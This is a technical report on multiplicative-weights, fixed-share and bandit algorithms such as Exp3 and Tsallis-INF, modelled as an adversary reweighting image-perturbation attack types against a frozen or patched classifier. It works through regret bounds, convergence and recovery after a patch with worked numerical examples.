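# Multiplicative-weights adversaries against a fixed learner: how attack types are reweighted, and when the process converges, overfits or cycles

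## The update rule, its regret bound and what "fixed learner" can mean

The multiplicative-weights method is a rule for choosing repeatedly from a fixed list of options without knowing in advance which will do best. It gives each option a weight. After every round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the option's latest payoff, then picks the next option at random with probability proportional to its weight. Researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory use it to make predictions, solve linear programs and play repeated games. It is also a natural model of an attacker who shifts effort towards the kinds of attack that work.

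Suppose an adversary is trying to make an image classifier mislabel pictures. It has five attack types: adding noise, rotating the picture, blurring it, shifting its colours and covering a patch of it. In each round it uses one type on a new picture, and the payoff is 1 if the classifier gets the label wrong and 0 otherwise. (Anything between 0 and 1 also works, such as the share of a batch that the classifier mislabels.) After each round, the adversary can check what payoff each of the five types would have earned on that picture. An adversary that sees only the result of the attack it tried has bandit feedback and needs a modified rule.

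In this report, "learner" means the classifier, even when it learns nothing. The original papers often reverse the terms. Their "learner" usually holds the weights, and an "adversary" or "environment" sets the payoffs.

### The rule

Write N for the number of attack types, T for the number of rounds, and g(t,i) for the payoff that type i earns, or would have earned, in round t. The adversary starts with a weight of 1 on every type. Each round then has three steps:

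1. Add up the weights to get the total W(t), and play type i with probability p(t,i) = w(t,i) / W(t).
2. Observe the payoffs g(t,1), …, g(t,N).
3. Set w(t+1,i) = w(t,i) × exp(η × g(t,i)).

The learning rate η sets how much one round changes the weights. At η = 0.1135, a value that the next subsection explains, a success multiplies a type's weight by about 1.12 and a failure leaves it unchanged. All five types start at 20%. If noise and rotation succeed in the first round and the other three fail, noise and rotation rise to 21.4% each and the others drop to 19.1%. Because the factors multiply, a type's weight after any number of rounds is exp(η × its total payoff). The ratio between two weights therefore depends only on the difference between their total payoffs, not on when the successes came. A type that is ten successes ahead of another has 3.1 times its weight, and one that is forty ahead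 has about 94 times.

The adversary keeps playing types that are behind because an opponent could predict its choice if it always played the leading type. Scarlett (2024), in *CS5275 Lecture 6*, gives the standard example for a forecaster with two experts, and it carries over directly. Suppose the adversary chooses between two attack types without randomness, and the learner blocks whichever type is coming next and leaves the other open. The adversary never succeeds, yet the better of its two types would have succeeded in at least half of the rounds. If the adversary chooses at random, the learner can no longer be certain which type is coming next.

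Several fields arrived at the rule separately. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace a similar idea to fictitious play, a procedure from the game theory of the early 1950s in which each player picks the best answer to the opponent's past behaviour. Multiplicative weights is a softer version that favours the best answer without committing to it. In machine learning, Littlestone's Winnow algorithm came first, followed by Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, which takes a weighted vote among experts and cuts the weight of every expert who was wrong. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended weighted majority from right-or-wrong votes to any bounded loss and called the result Hedge. Hedge multiplies each weight by β raised to the power of the loss.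 With β = exp(−η) and loss = 1 − payoff, this is the rule above up to a factor common to all options, which cancels in the probabilities. The 2012 survey presents these and many other algorithms under one template, with the factor 1 − η × loss in place of the exponential.

### Regret and its bound

How well does the rule do? The usual yardstick is regret: the total payoff of the best single option in hindsight, minus the payoff actually obtained. Let G* be the total for the best single attack type over T rounds, and let G be the adversary's expected total, the sum over all rounds and types of p(t,i) × g(t,i). Regret is then G* − G. (The actual number of successes scatters around G, with a standard deviation of at most about 16 over 1,000 rounds.)

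Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* bounds regret by tracking the logarithm of the total weight W. The book uses losses, and the same argument for payoffs is as follows.

The total weight is at least as large as the weight of the best type, which ends at exp(ηG*). The total started at N. So

ln [W(T+1) / W(1)] ≥ ηG* − ln N.

For an estimate from the other side, look at one round. The ratio W(t+1)/W(t) equals the sum over i of p(t,i) × exp(η g(t,i)), which is the average of exp(η × payoff) under the adversary's own probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma limits averages of this kind: if X lies between 0 and 1, then ln E[exp(ηX)] ≤ η E[X] + η²/8. Applying the lemma in every round and adding up gives

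ln [W(T+1) / W(1)] ≤ ηG + η²T/8.

Put the two estimates together and divide by η:

G* − G ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8.

The 8 comes from a bound on variance, which *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) derives from first principles. The second derivative of ln E[exp(ηX)] with respect to η is the variance of X under a tilted distribution, where the original probabilities are reweighted by exp(ηX). Since X lies between 0 and 1, this variance is at most 1/4, and integrating 1/4 twice gives η²/8.

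The two terms of the bound pull against each other. A small η makes ln N / η large, because the adversary takes a long time to leave its uniform start. A large η makes ηT/8 large, because the adversary overreacts to single rounds. For five types and 1,000 rounds, η = 0.01 gives a bound of 162 successes and η = 1 gives 127. The best choice is η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the terms equal and yields

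G* − G ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

With N = 5 and T = 1,000, the best η is about 0.1135 and the bound is about 28 successes, or 0.028 per round. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the total bound but halves the bound per round. The bound grows slowly with the number of types, and with 500 instead of five it is only about 56.

This choice of η requires knowing T beforehand. An adversary that does not know T can set η to √(8 ln N / t) in round t. *Prediction Learning and Games* shows that this roughly doubles the bound, to about 57 in the example.

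No rule can do much better in general. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) describes a case in which a fair coin toss decides every option's result. No method of choosing can average more than T/2 successes, but the luckiest of many options will finish roughly √(T ln N / 2) above that. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) proves a lower bound for finite N and T with the same leading constant. The match applies when N and T are large, though. With five types and 1,000 rounds, the coin tosses force a regret of about 18, which leaves some room for improvement below 28.

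### What the bound covers

The proof assumes nothing about the payoffs except their range. They need not be random, independent or stable over time. Arora and colleagues let an opponent set them with full knowledge of the current probabilities, as long as the adversary's random draw stays hidden until the payoffs are set. The same theorem can therefore apply to a classifier that never changes and to one that retrains after every round.

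The bound is general, but it compares the adversary only with the best *single* attack type. A fixed mixture of types would do no better, as the lecture notes *Multiplicative Weights (MW)* point out, because it earns an average of what its members earn and so cannot beat the best of them. A schedule that switches between types can beat the best single type. Suppose that, over 1,000 rounds, noise always works in the first 500 and never afterward, while rotation does the reverse. Either type alone scores 500 and switching at the right moment scores 1,000, but the bound guarantees only about 472.

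G* also comes from the payoffs the learner produced in response to this adversary. If the classifier retrains on the noisy pictures it got wrong, noise will look weak in the record partly because the adversary used it so much. An adversary that had used noise sparingly would have faced a different classifier. So an adversary can have low regret against a learner that adapts without having attacked it in the best possible way.

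The bound is also uninformative when the learner is sturdy. If the best of the five types succeeds only 20 times in 1,000 rounds, an adversary that never succeeds is still "within 28" of it. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* gives a sharper bound for this case, √(2G* ln N) + ln N, where G* is the best type's number of successes. Here it is just under 10. To tune η for this bound, the adversary needs a good guess at G* in advance.

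### Games, values and two kinds of convergence

So far the learner has been whatever produces the payoffs. When it also has options to choose from, the contest becomes a game, and a zero-sum game if one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the learner can answer each picture with either of two models, and the adversary has two attack types with these success rates:

| | Denoising model | Rotation-trained model |
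|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rotation | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A best response is the option with the highest payoff against what the other side is doing. Rotation is the best response to the denoising model, and noise is the best response to the rotation-trained model. A learner that sticks to one model therefore concedes a payoff of at least 0.6. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between the models, each attack succeeds half of the time. If the adversary uses noise a quarter of the time and rotation otherwise, it succeeds half of the time against either model. Such probabilities over options are called mixed strategies. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium because neither side gains by deviating alone. The value of the game, which is the payoff when both sides play their best, is 0.5.

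Von Neumann's minmax theorem guarantees that every finite zero-sum game has a value. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, derive the theorem from a regret bound and show what the bound guarantees a player. The adversary's equilibrium mixture would earn at least the value against anything the learner does, and the best single type does at least as well as that mixture. So the adversary's average payoff is at least the value minus its regret per round, or about 0.48 after 1,000 rounds of this small game. The payoff can be much higher against a learner that plays badly.

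An adversary's payoff can be close to the value of the game while its strategy is far from equilibrium. *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (2016) makes this point about Freund and Schapire's later version of the result. Average play is the mean of the strategies used so far, and last-round play is the strategy in use now. If an adversary alternates between pure noise and pure rotation, its average play settles at half of each, but its last-round play never settles. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) defines last-iterate convergence as the stronger property, in which the round-t strategies themselves approach equilibrium as t grows. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) restates the known result that when both sides of a zero-sum game reweight, plain multiplicative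 weights converges only on average.

### Three meanings of "fixed learner"

The term "fixed learner" has at least three meanings, and whether the adversary's weights converge depends on which one applies.

A "fixed learner" can mean a classifier with frozen parameters. The classifier doesn't change between rounds, so each attack type has a constant success rate on pictures drawn from the same source. If one type has the highest rate, its lead in total successes keeps growing and its probability tends to 1. The adversary's average play and last-round play both converge to the best response.

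A "fixed learner" can also mean a fixed training rule. The parameters change, but always by the same procedure, such as retraining on the latest mistakes. The weak learner in Freund and Schapire's 1996 paper is an example. Given any weighting of a set of examples, it returns a classifier that does somewhat better than chance under that weighting. Its output therefore depends on what the adversary did before. The regret bound still applies in full, but it does not determine where the weights go. They may converge, or they may keep moving because each change in the weights changes the learner's output, which then changes the weights again.

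Lastly, it can mean a fixed mixed strategy, as with a learner that draws one of its two models at random each round with probabilities that never change. On average, this is equivalent to a frozen classifier. If the learner uses the denoising model 70% of the time, noise succeeds at a rate of 0.38 and rotation at 0.54, and the weights move to rotation. At exactly 50%, the two attacks are equally successful on average, so the gap between their totals is a random walk. With a constant η, the probability of playing noise then swings close to 0 and close to 1 without ever settling. This 50% mixture is the learner's equilibrium strategy, and it is the only fixed mixture in this game against which the weights do not converge. The swings do not lower the adversary's expected success rate, which is 0.5 for every mixture of the two attacks.

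## A frozen classifier with every attack type scored each round

The simplest learner to attack is a frozen classifier. Suppose the adversary also scores all five attack types in every round, on a batch of pictures so large that the payoff for each type i equals its true success rate, μ_i. This exact scoring makes the payoffs constant, so a formula gives the weights in every later round.

### The weights in closed form

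After T rounds, type i has a total payoff of Tμ_i and a weight of exp(ηTμ_i). Its share, meaning the probability that the adversary uses it next, is

p_i = exp(ηTμ_i) / S(T), where S(T) = exp(ηTμ_1) + … + exp(ηTμ_N).

Take success rates of 0.5 for noise, 0.4 for rotation, 0.3 for blurring, 0.2 for colour shifts and 0.1 for covering, with η = 0.1. The shares develop as follows:

| Rounds completed | Noise | Rotation | Other three together | Expected success rate |
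|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.300 |
| 100 | 64% | 23% | 13% | 0.445 |
| 300 | 95% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.495 |
| 460 | 99% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.499 |

The time this takes depends mainly on the gap between the two best types. Call that gap Δ. After T rounds, the second-best type has exp(−ηΔT) times the weight of the best, and no other type has more than that. The best type's share therefore lies between 1/(1 + (N−1)exp(−ηΔT)) and 1/(1 + exp(−ηΔT)). Solving for T shows that the share reaches 1 − ε no earlier than

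ln[(1−ε)/ε] / (ηΔ)

rounds, and at most ln(N−1)/(ηΔ) rounds after that. For a share of 99% the two limits are 460 and 598 rounds. The example is at the early end because three of its types are far behind. If all four trailing types had a rate of 0.4, it would take the full 598. If rotation succeeded at a rate of 0.49 instead of 0.4, the wait would be about 4,600 rounds.

An adversary that knew the classifier was frozen could identify the best attack type from one round of exact scores and use it from then on. Multiplicative weights shifts toward that type gradually because the rule also has to work when the payoffs change.

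### Why the weights cannot cycle

The formula for the shares makes sense for fractional T as well, so the actual rounds are points on a smooth curve. Write m for the expected success rate, the sum of p_i × μ_i. Differentiating the shares gives

dp_i/dT = η p_i (μ_i − m).

Types that do better than the current average gain share, and the others lose it. Multiplying each line by μ_i and adding up gives the change in m itself:

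dm/dT = η × (Σ p_i μ_i² − m²).

The bracket is the variance of the success rates under the current shares. A variance is never negative, so the expected success rate never falls. In the example, the variance starts at 0.02, which makes m rise by 0.002 per round. After 100 rounds, the variance is down to 0.0075 and m rises proportionally more slowly.

This rules out cycles, because the weights can return to an earlier state only if m returns to its earlier value, and m rises strictly as long as two types with different rates are in use. The weights also can't keep coming back close to an earlier state, since the closed form has a limit. The argument works for every η, however large. If two types tie for the highest rate, exact scoring keeps their weights equal and each ends with half.

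*Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (Abdelraouf and Shamma, 2026) uses a more general form of the same fact. Softmax, the function that turns total payoffs into probabilities, has a positive semidefinite matrix of derivatives. This means that when a round's payoffs are added to the totals, the new probabilities earn at least as much as the old ones under those same payoffs. The gains accumulate against a frozen learner because it produces the same payoffs every round. If the learner adapts, the next round's payoffs may differ, and the new probabilities can then earn less than the old ones.

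### Regret that stops growing

In the general regret bound, ln N/η + ηT/8, the second term grows with the number of rounds, T. When the learner is frozen and scoring is exact, that term becomes a constant.

This is because m is the derivative of (ln S(T))/η, so the area under m from 0 to T is [ln S(T) − ln N]/η. If μ* is the best type's rate, S(T) is at least exp(ηTμ*), and this area is at least Tμ* − (ln N)/η. The area under μ* is Tμ*, so the area between μ* and m is at most (ln N)/η, however large T is.

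The adversary plays in whole rounds, so its regret is a sum of the shortfalls μ* − m and not an area. The shortfall never increases from one round to the next, and for such a sequence the sum exceeds the area by at most its first term, which is at most 1. So

G* − G ≤ ln N/η + 1.

With five types and η = 0.1, the limit on regret is 17.1 successes. The actual regret levels off at about 16.2, with most of it accumulating in the first few hundred rounds.

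A larger η would reduce this further, so tuning η for the worst case has a drawback. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes ln N/η equal to √(T ln N / 8), which is half the worst-case bound. The adversary's regret therefore still grows with the square root of the planned number of rounds, even though a frozen classifier is the easiest learner to face. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) proves that this happens even when one option is always right and all the others are always wrong.

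### The replicator equation

The equation for dp_i/dT above is, apart from the factor η, the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, where p_i is the share of a population that belongs to type i and μ_i is that type's fitness, meaning how fast it reproduces. The fittest type takes over, and the population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. The adversary's attack types correspond to strains competing in a constant environment, because the classifier is frozen.

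In general, the equation only approximates multiplicative weights. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) derives the rule by taking Euler steps along the total payoffs, which means treating each total as linear during a round and then correcting the slope. This introduces an error whenever the payoffs change within the round. Against a frozen learner the totals are linear, so there is no error.

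The error matters when payoffs depend on what the players do. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) studies a congestion game with two options, where each option becomes less attractive as more of the population uses it. The replicator equation always converges in this game. Exponential weights with large enough steps makes the equilibrium unstable and, in almost all cases, produces chaos in the formal sense that uncountably many starting points have paths that repeatedly come close together and drift apart again. Constant payoffs remove the feedback that causes this.

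*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) notes that exponential weights has constant regret in continuous time, whatever the payoffs are. The ηT/8 term in the general bound therefore comes entirely from acting in discrete rounds. Against a frozen learner, acting in discrete rounds adds at most one success to the regret.

### What the limit means

By the end of the run, the adversary uses only noise and succeeds half of the time. Noise is the best response to this classifier, so no mixture or sequence of the five types has a higher expected success rate. The method is therefore a reasonable way to measure how exploitable a fixed model is by a given list of attacks.

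Reweighting against a frozen classifier doesn't produce an equilibrium strategy, though. In the earlier game with two models, suppose the learner always uses the denoising model, against which rotation succeeds at a rate of 0.6 and noise at 0.2. With η = 0.1 and equal starting weights, the adversary reaches the equilibrium mixture of one quarter noise and three quarters rotation after about 27 rounds, then keeps moving towards pure rotation. Its payoff rises to 0.6, 0.1 above the value of the game. But if the learner then switches to the rotation-trained model, pure rotation gets only 0.4, while the equilibrium mixture would still get 0.5. The final weights are fitted to one classifier and can work poorly against others.

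### Noisy scores and winners by chance

In practice an adversary tests each type on a limited number of pictures. Suppose that each round it scores each type on one new picture, drawn separately for each type, so every payoff is 0 or 1. The log of the ratio between two types' weights is then η times the difference between their numbers of successes. With success rates of 0.5 for noise and 0.4 for rotation, noise's lead grows by 0.1 successes per round on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7 per round. After 100 rounds noise leads by about 10 successes, give or take 7, and rotation has a 7% chance of being ahead. After 300 rounds that chance falls to 0.6%.

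The better type's average lead grows in proportion to T and the scatter only in proportion to √T, so the better type eventually pulls ahead. Mourtada and Gaïffas split a run into an early phase dominated by noise, which lasts on the order of ln N/Δ² rounds, where Δ is the gap, and a later phase in which the best option pulls away. They show that, when results are independent from round to round, an adversary whose learning rate falls as √(ln N / t) keeps its expected regret below (4 ln N + 25)/Δ for a run of any length. For five types and a gap of 0.1, this bound is 314 successes, which improves on the ordinary worst-case bound for the same learning rates only after about 61,000 rounds. The practical benefit seems to come much sooner. In their simulations with ten options and a gap of 0.1, averaged over 50 runs, the falling learning rate had a small, flat regret, close to that of always playing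 the current leader, while the constant rate did visibly worse.

Testing all attack types on the same picture usually reduces the random variation in the gaps between their success counts, because some pictures are easy to attack by any method. In the extreme case, the noise attack succeeds on every picture where rotation does and on another 10% of pictures. Rotation can never be ahead, and the standard deviation of the noise attack's lead after 100 rounds is 3 successes, compared with 7 when the two are tested on separate pictures. Mourtada and Gaïffas point out that a larger learning rate is safe in such cases.

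If two types are equally good, however, the log-ratio of their weights is a random walk that never settles, as it was against the learner that tosses a fair coin between its models. If both types succeed at a rate of 0.5 and the adversary scores them independently, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 7.1 after 10,000 rounds at η = 0.1. One type holds more than 99% of the weight when the log-ratio is beyond 4.6 in either direction. This happens in about 52% of runs, which then appear to have a clear winner even though the types are equally good.

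The evidence behind such a winner is weak. A lead of 46 successes in 10,000 rounds, a difference of less than half a percentage point in observed success rates, is enough to give one type over 99% of the weight. The probability of such a lopsided result rises from 4% after 1,000 rounds to 84% after 100,000. Lowering η for longer runs prevents this increase. If η = √(8 ln 2 / T), the probability that one of two equal types ends with over 99% of the weight is about 0.6% for any large T.

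Chance dominance costs the adversary nothing, but it can mislead a defender who reads the weights as a list of weaknesses. If noise happens to hold 99% and the defender fixes only noise, rotation still succeeds half of the time. Comparing the success rates themselves, with their margins of error, avoids the mistake. (If the adversary reuses a small set of test pictures instead of drawing new ones, a type that is lucky on that set stays ahead for good.)

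### After one patch

Suppose scoring is exact and the defender patches the classifier once, after 300 rounds. Until then, noise attacks succeed at a rate of 0.5 and rotation attacks at 0.4. The patch lowers the success rate of noise to 0.05 and leaves rotation at 0.4.

Noise had built up a lead of 0.1 × 300 = 30 successes over rotation. That lead now shrinks by 0.35 per round, so rotation needs 30/0.35, or about 86 rounds, to catch up. Had the classifier been frozen for 3,000 rounds before the patch, the lead would have been 300 and catching up would take about 857 rounds. For most of that time, the adversary would keep using an attack that almost never works. Raising η doesn't help, because it magnifies the old lead and the new losses equally.

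The adversary's regret does not show this. When rotation catches up with noise in the longer run, each has earned about 1,543 successes. The adversary is only about 9 behind either of them, but more than 300 behind an adversary that used noise before the patch and rotation afterwards.

Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, saw the same thing in a simulated prediction task. They ran 1,400 rounds with 20,000 experts, and the best expert changed every 200 rounds among three of them. The plain rule learned the first expert and then got stuck with it. It did well whenever that expert was the best again and no better than a typical expert otherwise. This happened because the segments were equally long, so the second expert had only just caught up with the first when its turn ended.

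### The fixed-share rule

The standard remedy is to stop any weight from becoming too small to recover. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced a modification now called fixed share. After each ordinary update, every type gives up a small fraction of its share, and the rule distributes the proceeds among the types. In the form that Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, use, the new share of type i is

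(1 − α) × v_i + α/N,

where v_i is the share that the ordinary update would have given it. The version in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) has each type give only to the *other* types, which is the same rule with a slightly different α.

No share can now fall below α/N. With α = 0.001 and five types, the floor is 0.02%. Starting from that floor, rotation takes at most ln(N/α)/(0.35η) rounds to overtake noise after the patch, or 243 rounds at η = 0.1. In the example it takes a little over 100, because rotation's share before the patch is about 2%, well above the floor. Recovery takes the same time whether the classifier was frozen for 3,000 rounds or 3 million.

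However, the adversary never fully concentrates on the best type. While the classifier is frozen, noise settles at about 96% of the weight and the expected success rate at 0.492 instead of 0.5, a loss of 8 successes per 1,000 rounds. A larger α speeds up recovery but lowers the success rate further. At α = 0.01, noise holds only about 65% of the weight and the success rate drops to 0.43.

Both sides of the trade appear in the bound that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove. Compare the adversary with the best schedule that switches between types k times. Its shortfall is at most

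ln N/η + ηT/8 + (k/η) ln(N/α) + ((T − 1 − k)/η) ln(1/(1−α)).

The first two terms are familiar. The third grows with the number of switches, and the fourth adds roughly α/η for every round without a switch. If the number of switches k is known, the best α is k/(T − 1), which makes the expected number of switches equal to the actual number. In the earlier case where noise works only in the first 500 rounds and rotation only in the next 500, fixed share with α = 1/999 and η of about 0.3 guarantees about 925 successes, compared with 472 for the plain rule.

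Those settings require the adversary to know in advance roughly how often the learner will change, and sharing doesn't always help. In Bousquet and Warmuth's main experiment, fixed share recovered after every change. But in another, they alternated one expert's segments of 200 rounds with a second expert's segments of 50, and fixed share did worse than the plain rule. The short segments ended before the second expert's weight had grown large enough to matter, so an adversary in the same situation would have done worse with sharing than without it.

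Discounting old payoffs also shortens the adversary's memory, but it limits how far the weights can concentrate. If the adversary multiplies every total by 0.99 before adding the new payoff, the totals level off at 100 times the success rates. At η = 0.1, the weights then settle permanently at the values the plain rule reaches after 100 rounds, with noise at 64%. Abdelraouf and Shamma note that the continuous-time rule loses its constant regret bound when old payoffs are discounted in this way.

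Bousquet and Warmuth propose a different rule for cases in which old conditions return. It redistributes the shared weight according to the adversary's past weights, emphasizing recent ones, instead of equally among all types. An attack type that once worked therefore keeps more weight than one that never did. In their simulations, this rule recovered faster than ordinary fixed share whenever a former best expert became the best again. A once-successful attack would return in this way if the defender withdrew a patch.

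## Choosing attack types when only the tried attack is observed

An adversary attacking a language model often can't check what its other attack types would have achieved. Every attempt uses a query and may also count towards the result, as in a contest that allows 200 conversations and scores all of them. When the adversary sees only the result of the attack it tried, it has bandit feedback. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays out.

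### Why the plain rule fails

The obvious adaptation is to raise the weight of the attack just tried if it succeeds and leave the other weights unchanged. This treats every untried attack as having a payoff of 0, so an attack type's total payoff depends on how often the adversary tried it as well as on how well it works.

Suppose noise succeeds at a rate of 0.5 and rotation at 0.4, and the adversary uses noise with probability p. On average, noise gains 0.5p successes per round and rotation gains 0.4(1 − p). If p is below 4/9, rotation gains faster even though it is the worse attack, and each gain makes the adversary use it more. With equal starting weights and η = 0.1, early luck makes the adversary settle permanently on rotation in about 24% of runs. Lowering η to 0.01 reduces this to about 1%. But a small η doesn't help if noise starts with a low probability, perhaps because the defender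 has just withdrawn a patch against it. At p = 0.1, for example, noise gains 0.05 per round and rotation gains 0.36.

### Exp3

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, repaired the rule with two changes. Their algorithm, Exp3, is a variant of Hedge with an extra parameter γ between 0 and 1. Each round has three steps:

1. Set the probability of each type to p(t,i) = (1 − γ) × w(t,i)/W(t) + γ/N, and draw a type.
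2. Observe the payoff of that type and divide it by the probability of drawing it. This is the type's estimated payoff for the round. Every other type gets an estimate of 0.
3. Multiply each weight by exp(η × estimated payoff), where η = γ/N.

The division makes up for the rounds in which the adversary tried something else. If type i would earn x in this round, the adversary sees x with probability p and records x/p, and otherwise records 0. The expected estimate is

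p × (x/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = x.

The estimate is therefore unbiased for every type, however rarely the adversary uses it. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

The estimate is also very noisy for rarely tried attacks. Its expected square is p × (x/p)² = x²/p, so its variance is x²(1/p − 1). For an attack that would succeed, the variance is 4 if the adversary tries it 20% of the time and about 72 if it tries it 1.4% of the time. Suppose an attack's probability stays at 1.4% for 100 rounds and it would succeed in every round, for a true total of 100. The estimated total is about 73 if the adversary tries the attack once and about 146 if it tries it twice. The adversary has a 25% chance of never trying it, which gives an estimate of 0.

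The uniform exploration in the first step limits this by keeping every probability at or above γ/N. No estimate can then exceed N/γ, and no single success can multiply a weight by more than e, about 2.7. Exploration also lets the adversary notice an attack that fails at first but starts working later.

### What the guarantee is worth after 1,000 rounds

Auer and colleagues bound Exp3's regret with the same total-weight argument used for full scoring, but with estimates in place of payoffs. The main difference is that the term bounding the adversary's overreaction to single rounds now contains the squared estimates, each multiplied by the probability of its type. In expectation, a type with probability p and payoff x contributes p × x²/p = x², so a rare attack's small probability cancels the large variance of its estimate. Each of the N types can still contribute up to 1 per round, so the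 overreaction term grows like ηNT instead of ηT.

Their theorem, with G* again the total for the best single type and G now the adversary's actual total, is

G* − E[G] ≤ (e − 1)γG* + (N ln N)/γ.

Tuning γ for a run of T rounds limits the regret to about 2.62 √(TN ln N). For N = 5 and T = 1,000, the best γ is about 0.068 and the bound is about 235 successes, compared with 28 under full scoring. Full scoring therefore guarantees a regret of at most 0.028 per round after 1,000 rounds, and the adversary would need about 69,000 rounds to reach the same bound when it observes only the tried attack.

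In the running example, the best type earns 500 successes on average, and putting G* = 500 into the theorem gives a regret of at most 176. Exp3 therefore averages at least 324 successes, while picking types at random averages 300. With 500 attack types, the tuned regret bound is over 4,600 successes in 1,000 rounds, which guarantees nothing, compared with 56 under full scoring.

These are worst-case figures, and Exp3 may do much better in a particular run. Auer and colleagues also prove that every rule has a regret of at least √(NT)/20 on some set of success rates. Here that is only 3.5 successes, far below their upper bound.

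The bound is on expected regret. A single run can have much higher regret, on the order of T^(3/4), because the estimates are noisy. A modified version, Exp3.P, gives rarely tried types a bonus for uncertainty and has a bound that holds with high probability. At 95% confidence, that bound is about 1,500 successes for five types and 1,000 rounds, which is more than the number of rounds, so it is also uninformative at this budget.

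### UCB and Thompson sampling

If the classifier is frozen, each attack type has a fixed success rate, and the adversary can use simpler rules that rely on this. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, always tries the type with the highest value of

observed success rate + c √(ln n / n_i),

where n is the number of trials so far, n_i is the number with type i, and c sets the strength of the bonus for types with few trials. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each type's success rate, draws one value from each distribution, and tries the type with the highest draw. A type with a short record has a wide distribution and still wins some draws. Neither rule multiplies weights.

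Zimmert and Seldin (2018) explain in *Tsallis-INF* that, with fixed success rates, the achievable regret is on the order of the sum of ln T/Δ_i over the inferior types, where Δ_i is how far type i's success rate falls short of the best. To reach it, the adversary should try each inferior type i in round t with a probability of about 1/(Δ_i² t). The trials of type i then add up to about ln T/Δ_i², and each loses Δ_i successes on average. Many more trials would lose too many successes, and many fewer would make the adversary too likely to settle on the wrong attack.

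Between 1,000 and 1,000,000 rounds, ln T doubles while √T grows 32-fold. Exp3 is therefore an inefficient choice for a long attack on a frozen learner. At γ = 0.068, the adversary chooses at random in 6.8% of rounds throughout the run, and in the running example it loses about 14 successes per 1,000 rounds as a result.

The logarithmic bound is consistent with the lower bound of √(NT)/20 because, as Auer and colleagues point out, the logarithmic bound applies when the success rates stay fixed while T grows. The lower bound uses success rates chosen for a given T to be so close together that no rule can reliably tell them apart within T trials. An adversary with a few hundred trials and several similar attack types faces the same difficulty, even if the learner is frozen.

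Exp3 has the advantage that its guarantee doesn't require fixed success rates. Auer and colleagues let the payoffs follow any sequence set in advance, and they extend the method to repeated games in which the adversary doesn't know the payoff table. In the earlier game with two attacks and two models, whose value is 0.5, Exp3 guarantees an average payoff of about 0.40 after 1,000 rounds against any learner, compared with 0.48 with full scoring.

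UCB has no such protection. It chooses without randomness, so a learner that knows the rule and the past results can block every attack, as in the earlier example with two types. UCB can also do badly when the learner isn't trying to counter it. Zimmert and Seldin tested a case in which one option always beats the rest by the same margin, but all success rates rise and fall together. With a margin of 0.1, the best attack would succeed 100% of the time in easy phases and 10% in hard ones, and the others 90% and 0%. Each phase was 1.6 times as long as the last. A defender that switches a general-purpose filter on and off would have a similar effect. Over runs of up to 10 million rounds, both UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, meaning that they kept falling behind the best option at a nearly constant rate. Both rules pool results from all phases, so an inferior attack tried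 mostly in easy phases can look better than the best attack tried mostly in hard ones. The shifts had almost no effect on Exp3.

### Tsallis-INF

Does an adversary have to know in advance whether the learner will change? Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, Tsallis-INF, has near-optimal guarantees in both cases without that knowledge. It uses importance-weighted estimates like Exp3, but replaces the exponential with an inverse square. Let L_i be the estimated total loss of type i, where loss is 1 minus payoff. The probability of type i in round t is

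p_i = 4 / [η_t (L_i − x)]², with η_t = 2/√t,

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Against a frozen learner, an inferior type falls behind by about Δ_i per round, so L_i − x is roughly Δ_i t when t is large. The formula gives p_i ≈ 1/(Δ_i² t), the exploration rate that leads to logarithmic regret. With a gap of 0.1, the adversary still tries the inferior attack about once every 1,000 rounds near round 100,000. The adversary needs no separate exploration step and doesn't need to know T or the gaps in advance.

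However the learner behaves, the regret is at most 4√(NT) + 1. This removes the factor √(ln N) from Exp3's bound, but the constant is larger, so the new bound is smaller only for 11 or more attack types. With five types and 1,000 rounds, it is about 284. If the success rates are fixed, a second bound grows only with ln T. In the running example, this bound is smaller than the first after about 15,000 rounds. *Online Learning* (2019) presents a textbook version with the same two kinds of guarantee and larger constants.

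Both guarantees concern pseudo-regret, which compares the adversary with the type that has the best *expected* total, rather than the type that does best in a particular run. The logarithmic bound also assumes a single best type. Zimmert and Seldin suspect that this assumption is unnecessary, because adding options tied for best didn't increase regret in their experiments.

If a mostly frozen learner sometimes behaves differently, and this changes the payoffs by at most C successes in total, the regret bound rises by at most 2C. This doesn't solve the problem of a permanent patch, because regret is still measured against a single attack type used for the whole run. For that case, Auer and colleagues give a variant of Exp3 that bounds regret against schedules that switch between types, as fixed share does under full scoring. The bound grows with the number of switches.

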